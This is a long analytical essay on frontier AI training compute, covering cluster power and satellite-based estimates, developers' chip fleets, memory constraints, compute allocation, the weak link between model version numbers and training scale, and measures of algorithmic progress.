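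The H100 cluster could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP, the legal threshold, in about a month. Doing the same run in 90 days would take only about 32,500 H100s, which draw 47 megawatts. xAI had 100,000 chips of that generation running by September 2024, so a leading developer whose models stay below 1e26 FLOP in 2026 probably has a big enough cluster to exceed it. The gigawatt site would need about 36 days for the run of 1.5e27 FLOP that Nesov expects from Anthropic.

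### What outsiders can see

A cluster that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. The builder needs planning permission and often an air-quality permit for its generators, and the utility may have to build a substation. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat, so more chips need more cooling equipment. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and type of cooling units, then use that to estimate the number of chips. They don't need the developer's cooperation, and much of the evidence appears months before training starts.

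Satellite images of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site near Memphis, help fill a gap in the company's reporting. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and calls its AI laboratory SpaceXAI, reported one gigawatt of computing capacity on March 31, 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Using a model based on satellite images, Epoch AI estimated that the site still had only its first 110,000 GB200s in January 2026 and that another 110,000 Blackwell chips came online by April. It put the chance that part of the second group was already working on December 31, 2025, at one in three.

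Chip sales are another early sign, because Nvidia and its competitors report revenue every quarter. But a sold chip may sit in a warehouse or an unfinished building. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were in operation by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Heating problems reportedly delayed the installation of many delivered GB200 racks for months in early 2025.

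Contracts can show who will use a cluster's chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. Anyone tracking only the buildings would have attributed all of that capacity to SpaceX's own model, Grok.

Colossus 1 is also a reasonable test of the arithmetic. By February 2025 it had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, which could do 6.2e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. xAI trained Grok 4 there, using an estimated 5e26 FLOP, and released it that July. An analyst could therefore have set a good upper limit on Grok 4's training compute five months before its release. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence for the method because outside estimates of Grok's training compute draw on what xAI has said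 about the same cluster.

Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models. Its size would have misled an analyst who used it to estimate the compute behind Meta's models, because the largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. In 90 days, those chips could do about 1e26 FLOP, a third of what the full cluster could do. Meta never released Behemoth.

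The capacity of a single site can also set too low a limit on the compute available for training a model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. That is about 3.3-fold a year, slower than the fivefold annual growth in the training compute of the largest models. But a developer can link several sites to train one model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. For a developer with several large sites, its total computing capacity is the safer upper limit.

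### How much computing power each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the AI chip fleets of five developers at the end of 2025. The figures cover the chips each developer uses for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
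| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
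| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images |

The estimate for OpenAI rests on the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new power went to the mix of Nvidia chips on sale at about that time, then added up the chips' speeds. For a separate estimate, it divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by the likely price of an hour on a chip. That gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

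OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled in each of those two years, while its computing power quadrupled, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Comparing sites by gigawatts alone would have understated the growth in computing power.

The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. Because OpenAI is a rival with a reason to make Anthropic look small, Epoch AI widened the interval. Some independent evidence supports the result. An Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. Anthropic's spending fits less well, since its cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power capacity at nearly three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added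 most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

The sizes of Google's and Meta's computing fleets are fairly well known, but it is harder to tell how much of each goes to the company's AI laboratory. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69 percent were running. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half also runs search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 46 percent, with an interval from 32 to 67 percent. For Meta, it guesses that about half goes to the AI laboratory and half to choosing posts and advertisements, and it describes this split as rough. These estimates support the claim that both laboratories had very large fleets, but they are too uncertain to support much of a ranking.

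SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval, but Epoch AI's pages give slightly different figures for it. The methodology gives 635,000, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000, because it accounts for the chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

These figures are all a year old, and the fleets have grown quickly since. A November data insight in Epoch AI's *Publications* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

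### Why memory matters as well as speed

Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be able to run the same models, because a model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters fill one terabyte. The same memory also holds the KV cache, a working record of the text the model is processing for each user. With many users, the cache can take up at least as much memory as the parameters.

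An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and Nvidia usually links eight H100s in one server, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The invented model from the first section has 1 trillion parameters in total, so with its cache it needs about 2 terabytes, or four servers. To generate text, the chips that share the model must exchange results at every layer for every token. These exchanges are fast inside a server but go over a much slower network between servers, so spreading a model over many servers makes each token slower and more expensive.

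Nvidia responded by making the tightly linked group bigger. Its GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each with 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the others. The rack has between 13 and 14 terabytes of fast memory, about 21 times as much as an H100 server. (Nvidia's figure of 30 terabytes includes slower memory attached to ordinary processors.) The invented model and its cache would fill about a seventh of a rack. A model with 8 trillion parameters and a cache of equal size would need 16 terabytes, or the memory of 25 H100 servers, and would have to be split across two racks.

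Google links its own chips, called TPUs, into larger groups called pods. A pod of its Ironwood generation has up to 9,216 chips and about 1.8 petabytes of fast memory, enough for models far larger than any developer is known to have trained. Anthropic also benefits because it rents TPUs from Google.

Memory limits reinforcement learning (RL) much as it limits serving customers, because the model has to generate its attempts token by token before it can learn from them. A developer with 100,000 H100s could therefore pretrain a model too large to train efficiently with RL or serve at a reasonable price on the same chips. GPT-4.5 may have been such a model. It was slow and expensive to use, and OpenAI released it in February 2025, before the company had many NVL72 racks.

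Pretraining is less affected, since the model processes long stretches of known text at once and the chips have more arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. Nvidia argues that large mixture-of-experts models need tightly linked groups of chips even for pretraining. The router sends tokens to experts on different chips at every layer, and the delays can add up until extra chips no longer make training faster. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the racks, but the mechanism is real. DeepSeek-V3's training reached ordinary BF16 utilisation on H800s, which come eight to a server, and this suggests that the limit is not severe for every model.

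In its November 2026 data insights, Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents would have understated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of about 1.8. Knowing whether a laboratory's new chips are in large linked groups helps in guessing what its next model will be like, because the laboratory can fully use a much larger model only if they are.

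### Why capacity is only an upper limit

The calculation of the largest feasible training run assumes that every chip is training the same model. In practice, customers use a large part of the fleet, and experiments use most of the rest.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between customers and research, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic gives research a larger share than OpenAI does. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing showed a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and that the company estimated less than a third of that went to serving customers.

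A large research compute budget doesn't necessarily mean large training runs. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) describes software progress as the result of trying ideas and seeing which ones work, with research compute used to run the trials.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total research spending on compute. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimates for 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used spending the companies disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted each released model's training compute, mostly taken from Epoch AI's database, to dollars using a range of utilisation rates and chip prices. They matched spending to models released one quarter later because developers pay for training before a release.

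| | Period of spending | Research spending on compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares of research spending that went to final training runs are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is too low because the research spending still includes work on them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing bought from other companies but not hardware of its own. Still, final runs make up less than a quarter of research spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

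Denain and Wu also hypothesized that a company behind the frontier should be able to put more of its budget into final runs, because it can copy what works and so needs fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Chips often sit idle during research while someone fixes a failed job or prepares the next one, whereas developers try hard to keep them busy during a final run. If final runs took 10 percent of spending and reached 40 percent utilisation, while experiments took the rest and reached 20 percent, final runs would account for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

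In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own compute use and proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that laboratories regularly publish how they allocate compute. One reason it gave, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), was that compute is one of the inputs to AI research that are easiest to verify. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development, and research led by AI systems took about 12 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

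These two percentages do little to narrow an estimate of training compute. They cover one week, so they would miss a final run that started a week later. They are shares of the research total and do not separate final runs from experiments. They may also overlap, because AI systems can do safety research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more complete disclosure, in which companies would log every job and publish the shares of their compute that go to customers, safeguards, capabilities research and other research, and the share that sits idle. An outside auditor would check the figures. The capabilities research category includes experiments, data generation and the training of better models. This suits the paper's goal of verifying a slowdown in AI development, but a company could still report the category's total accurately without revealing the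 size of its largest training run.

Rough estimates of how a laboratory divides its chips give a better guess at a model's training compute than raw capacity does. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 5.4e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation if every chip had worked on one model. If half the fleet was used for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs, about 87,000 H100-equivalents were available for those runs. These could do 2.7e26 FLOP in the same time, a twentieth of the first figure, and several models might have to share it. But the shares are yearly averages, and a laboratory can move far more of its chips to one run for a few weeks, so a realistic limit for a single model lies somewhere between the two figures.

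At the end of 2025, Anthropic's fleet could have done 1e26 FLOP in about two and a half days, yet by McCandlish's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Claude Mythos may be an exception. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates its training compute at around 1e27 FLOP, but bases this on Anthropic's overall compute supply and describes it as speculation. About 27 percent of the end-2025 fleet could have completed such a run in 90 days, but Anthropic could also have trained a model with a third as much compute and used the rest for experiments.

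## Why version numbers say little about scale

Companies choose model names to sell products, so nothing ties a version number to an amount of compute. A new number may stand for a newly pretrained model, for more reinforcement learning (RL) on an old one, or for a model smaller than the last. Many people still judge scale by these numbers, which requires no estimate of chips or power. The largest training run a developer can carry out changes mainly, though not only, when it opens a new cluster. Clusters are therefore a better guide than names to the next model's training compute.

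### When the numbers tracked compute

OpenAI's early names did follow scale. Epoch AI puts the increase at about a hundredfold for each whole number before GPT-5.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 1e21 | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2e23 | about 300-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | about 70-fold |

The GPT-2 figure is a round number based on Transformer's remark that 1e27 FLOP would repeat GPT-2's training a million times. The GPT-3 figure comes from the formula 6 × N × D, and the GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The hundredfold increase per version is an average of two quite different steps. This pattern held because pretraining used nearly all the compute and each whole-number version came from a new, much larger pretraining run.

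Even in those years, the newest public version number could be well behind the newest model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. ChatGPT launched that November on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

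If a whole number means a hundredfold, half a number should mean tenfold, or 2.1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's later cost comparison with Grok 4 suggests something of that order, so the name fitted the scale. Yet many people found the model disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a smaller model. (That name was a nickname. Anthropic had released the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same name as the version it replaced.)

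AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* credits GPT-4.5 with deep knowledge of the world and a low rate of invented facts, but judges that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 broadly beat it on benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, two months after GPT-4.5, so the version numbers do not follow the order of release.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. On the old pattern, training it would have taken about 2.1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5e25 FLOP, about a fortieth as much and very likely less than GPT-4.5 took. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

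Epoch AI attributes the drop mainly to cost. With new RL methods, tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and post-training started from a very small base. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, so tripling pretraining would add $400 million and tripling post-training only $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. It calls the tenfold reduction rough because the data were limited and the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

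These methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time. RL needs many trial runs and a large stock of good tasks, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since at least November 2023. It therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

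*gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), gives a less flattering account. It calls it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, until a run codenamed Spud succeeded around March 2026. On this view, OpenAI relied on post-training partly because its pretraining was not working. The two accounts are compatible, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. Both imply that OpenAI gave the number 5 to what it had ready to sell in the summer of 2025.

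### What a name can cover

AI Futures Project describes OpenAI's catalogue as a hidden family tree. Each product is a pretrained model with some amount of RL and perhaps a round of distillation, and its name doesn't identify which pretrained model it came from or what further training it received.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with very high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. It shelved the model in February, then released an "o3" in April with substantially different scores. The organisation behind ARC-AGI confirmed that this was not the model it had tested. AI Futures Project's best guess is that the December model was GPT-4o with RL, using about 100 times as much inference compute on those puzzles as the April model. It guesses that the April model was the cheaper GPT-4.1 with RL, and that OpenAI gave it the next available name. AI Futures Project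 saw no intent to deceive. Epoch AI thinks something similar happened with GPT-4.5, which was probably an attempt to build a "GPT-5".

This is good evidence that names follow no technical rule, but weaker evidence that marketing decides them, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company chooses them.

Later point releases gained more than the step to GPT-5 had. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 stood 2.9 points above o3. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, stood 8.3 points above GPT-5 Pro. (The "Pro" versions use more inference compute, so the fair comparison is between the two of them.)

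Changes in the underlying pretrained models also don't line up with the version numbers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets it as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 on. The news aggregator gentic.news identified Spud as probably GPT-5.5, with a new architecture and data mix. If both are right, OpenAI gave a new pretrained model only a half-number increase, to GPT-5.5, after giving a whole-number increase to GPT-5, whose pretraining had barely advanced.

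### How firmly hardware limits a run

Even before GPT-5 appeared, chip counts showed why the hundredfold pattern was bound to break. According to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so a hundred times the compute in the same period would take roughly 800,000 H100s. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to You's estimate for Transformer, and by one estimate serving customers took 44 percent of its compute. Even a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied about half of those chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible".

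The same arithmetic applies to any developer. A hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. Spreading the increase over three years lowers that to nearly fivefold, which You thought might be feasible.

A developer can also enlarge its biggest run without opening a new cluster. Running for 180 days instead of 90 doubles the total compute, and raising utilisation from 20 to 40 percent doubles it again. The developer can also link several sites or move chips from experiments to the run. Together, these measures might increase compute by a factor of four or more, but nowhere near a hundred. New clusters determine how fast the largest runs grow over several years, but the size of any one run also depends on these other choices.

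Forecasts based on capacity can also be wrong. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project worked out roughly what OpenAI could afford and assumed that it would spend that much on the model. The project expected a budget of about $2 billion, enough for 1e27 FLOP, most likely used to apply RL to GPT-4.5 or a new model of similar size. That was 20 times Epoch AI's later compute estimate, half the error that the version number would have produced.

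Assuming a plausible cluster gives a better limit. Brockman has said that OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips was for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The table's hardware column therefore assumes 100,000 chips running for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, with H100s for the first two models and GB200s for Astra.

| Model | Compute implied by the number | Compute the hardware allows | Outside estimate |
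|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1e26 | 3.1e26 | several times 6.4e25 |
| GPT-5 | 2.1e27 | 3.1e26 | 5e25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1e29 | 7.8e26 | none published |

For GPT-4.5, estimates from hardware and from the version number are about equally accurate. For GPT-5, the hardware estimate is about 6 times too high and the version-number estimate about 40 times too high. For Astra, the version-number estimate of 2.1e29 FLOP is absurd, because a run that size would take those 100,000 chips more than 60 years.

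### Epoch AI's forecast and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use far more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5 as well. Its main reason was that post-training could not stay cheap. In the illustration above, two tenfold increases raise the cost of post-training from $2 million to $200 million, the same as pretraining. Tripling post-training then costs as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI doubted that post-training could keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and it expected OpenAI to have many more chips by then. It also warned that shortages of pretraining text or of good RL tasks could hold training back.

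Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Grace Blackwells in NVL72 racks, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The headline correctly gives his figure as a count of GPUs, but the article's text gives it as a count of racks. At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 racks would draw about 15 gigawatts, roughly eight times the capacity OpenAI had disclosed for the end of 2025.

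If the chips were GB200s running at 40 percent utilisation, they would have passed the compute estimate for GPT-5 in about six days and 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 and a generous upper bound for GPT-4.5, in about 58 days. At 15 percent utilisation, reaching 5e26 FLOP would have taken 154 days, which is long for a single run. Still, the hardware and OpenAI's own description both support Epoch AI's forecast, which was very probably correct.

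OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no FLOP total, parameter count or token count. OpenAI has not published the length of the training run. When Stratechery asked whether Astra was newly pretrained, Brockman declined to discuss internal details, though he said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's loss chart doesn't supply the missing figures, and Raschka would still like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI may have returned to larger pretraining, as Epoch AI expected, or it may have put most of the extra compute into reinforcement learning.

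The improvement that came with the new whole number was also uneven. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored below 20 percent. OpenAI changed two settings when it ran Astra on that test, so the gap may be somewhat inflated. The score on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, rose from 22.4 to 64.6 percent. The score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 60.9 to 61.2.

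### When the bigger run loses

GPT-4.5 is a problem for anyone who wants to measure progress by cluster size instead of version numbers. An analyst who knew how many chips OpenAI had used would have expected it to beat Anthropic's smaller model at coding, but it did not, if You's account is accurate. Reasoning methods cannot explain the result, because neither model was a reasoning model. Anthropic seems to have had a better training recipe, at least for code.

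By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-5 but was not markedly better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, because good algorithms are harder to get than money. Astra came from OpenAI's largest run but scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, below Claude Opus 5's 63.1. Nesov thinks Opus 5 may have taken less than 1e26 FLOP.

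Even with these cases, the cluster used to train a model is a better guide to its training compute than its version number. But the cases show that compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Knowing the cluster helps most when comparing successive models from one developer, because training recipes change less within a company than between companies. Even then, more compute doesn't always mean a better model, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less.

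### What to ask when a model comes out

Readers can judge the scale of a new release more easily if they know whether its pretrained model is new, what hardware the developer trained it on, and how much RL it received.

Outsiders can find clues about the pretrained model behind a release. AI Futures Project looks first at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model knows little about events. If a reasoning model has a different cutoff from an earlier pretrained model, it very probably doesn't descend from it, unless the developer continued the pretraining on newer text. Price is a less reliable clue. GPT-4.5 cost about 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, but the project inferred that it was only about 5 times as large, because large models are disproportionately hard to serve and OpenAI may have charged extra to discourage use. If a developer publishes its pretraining loss,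 a clear drop is better evidence than either the cutoff or the price.

OpenAI and Nvidia together disclosed the number and type of chips used for Astra, so the length of the training run still has to be estimated. Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs were on the way. If they are the same type and OpenAI uses all of them to train one model, the largest feasible run will grow fourfold, whatever the company calls the model.

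The amount of RL is the hardest to determine. Loss doesn't help because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the RL stage. Before GPT-5, AI Futures Project thought the best share for post-training was between 20 and 90 percent of total compute. If Astra took 7.8e26 FLOP, that leaves between 7.8e25 and 6.2e26 FLOP for pretraining. The upper figure would make it by far OpenAI's largest known pretraining run, while the lower figure would probably make it smaller than GPT-4.5's.

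## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A FLOP count doesn't measure how much capability a developer gets from each operation. OpenAI got more from each operation with GPT-5, so the model could beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute. Analysts measure improvements in methods on the same scale as FLOP by calculating effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which is how many times more FLOP the old methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model.

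Suppose a laboratory trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026, each on 1e26 FLOP, and its methods become three times as efficient in between. Relative to 2025 methods, the second model's effective compute is 3e26 FLOP, and it should be about as good as a model trained on 3e26 FLOP with those methods. The laboratory could instead have matched its 2025 model in 2026 with about 3.3e25 FLOP. If it had also tripled its training compute, effective compute would have reached 9e26 FLOP.

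An effective-compute figure means little without its reference date. Measured from 2026, the second model's effective compute is just 1e26.

Distillation fits the definition poorly. In Epoch AI's example, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. This is a 30-fold gain in efficiency only if the count leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't help a developer build a model better than the teacher.

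### How analysts measure efficiency

Most estimates come from models that developers have already released. For each model the analyst needs the training compute, a capability score and the release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates them with a formula that amounts to this:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase in compute adds k points if the training recipe stays the same. The variable b represents the recipe's quality, so b rises over time as algorithms improve.

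For example, suppose k is 10 points, and a new model scores 8 points more than a model trained on the same compute a year earlier. Gaining those 8 points from compute alone would have taken 6.3 times as much compute (10 to the power 0.8), so efficiency rose 6.3-fold. If k were 15, the same 8 points would imply a 3.4-fold gain, and if k were 5, a 40-fold gain. The paper estimates k from groups of models that share a recipe, and much of the uncertainty in its final answer comes from k.

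These fits can also go wrong because laboratories differ. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

A simpler method is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. The method measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, and developers who are catching up can copy or distil existing models. With few models, it can also produce nonsense. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and,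 by the estimates Ho used, took a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a fivefold gain every month, the yearly gain would be 244 million-fold.

Experiments avoid the problem of missing data because researchers know exactly how much compute each run used. They train an old design and a new one side by side and record how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) calls the ratio a compute-equivalent gain. However, a university can afford only small runs.

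Speed contests are a public version of the same experiment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, using eight H100s and a fixed collection of web text. The starting recipe, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, took 45 minutes. By 2025 contestants had cut this to under three minutes, a more than 15-fold speedup on the same chips and data.

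Clock time is an imperfect measure of FLOP savings, since faster code and 8-bit arithmetic save time without removing any operations. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that FLOP savings nevertheless track time savings well and that the improvements that save only time look relatively minor. A more serious problem is that contestants tune everything for one tiny model, and their tricks may not work on a large one. The starting recipe was also old-fashioned, so some early records came from techniques that developers elsewhere already used.

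### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Ho's essay collects that estimate and several later ones, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and adds his own guess from February 2026.

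| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95 percent) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95 percent) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95 percent, across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80 percent) |
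| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | none given |
| Gundlach, later estimate | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | none given |
| Epoch AI (Ho), 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 percent) |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

These ranges are very wide. Over five years, a threefold annual gain multiplies effective compute by 243, while a tenfold annual gain multiplies it by 100,000. A single forecast that combines the FLOP trend with one of these rates would leave out most of the uncertainty.

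The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The low ones hold the data fixed or cover only pretraining, while the high ones count anything that improved low-compute models, including post-training and distillation. Ho thinks "several times a year" is defensible because it is consistent with the results of different methods. As an example that needs no statistics, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which was trained five years earlier with about the same compute and scored far lower on the MMLU exam questions. From this he calculates algorithmic progress of twofold to fivefold a year.

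Ho is uneasy about his own best guess, however. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both models are Transformers and the differences between them look modest.

### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

One explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They started with the LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens.

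They first took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, such as the optimiser and the way the network encodes word order. Most of these improvements raised compute efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, raised it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisers brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

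The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of about 5.3, and 29 times to reach a loss of about 4.4, which takes a larger run. By contrast, the gap between a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one was the same at every size they tried.

The scaling formula shows why the first gap grows. Suppose the old design's loss above the floor is A/C^a and the new design's is B/C^b, where C is compute. To match a new-design run of C, the old design needs a multiple of C that grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). If b equals a, the multiple never changes. If b is 20 percent larger than a, the multiple grows 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. An 8-fold advantage in a small run then becomes about 127-fold in a run a million times larger,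 even with no further algorithmic improvements.

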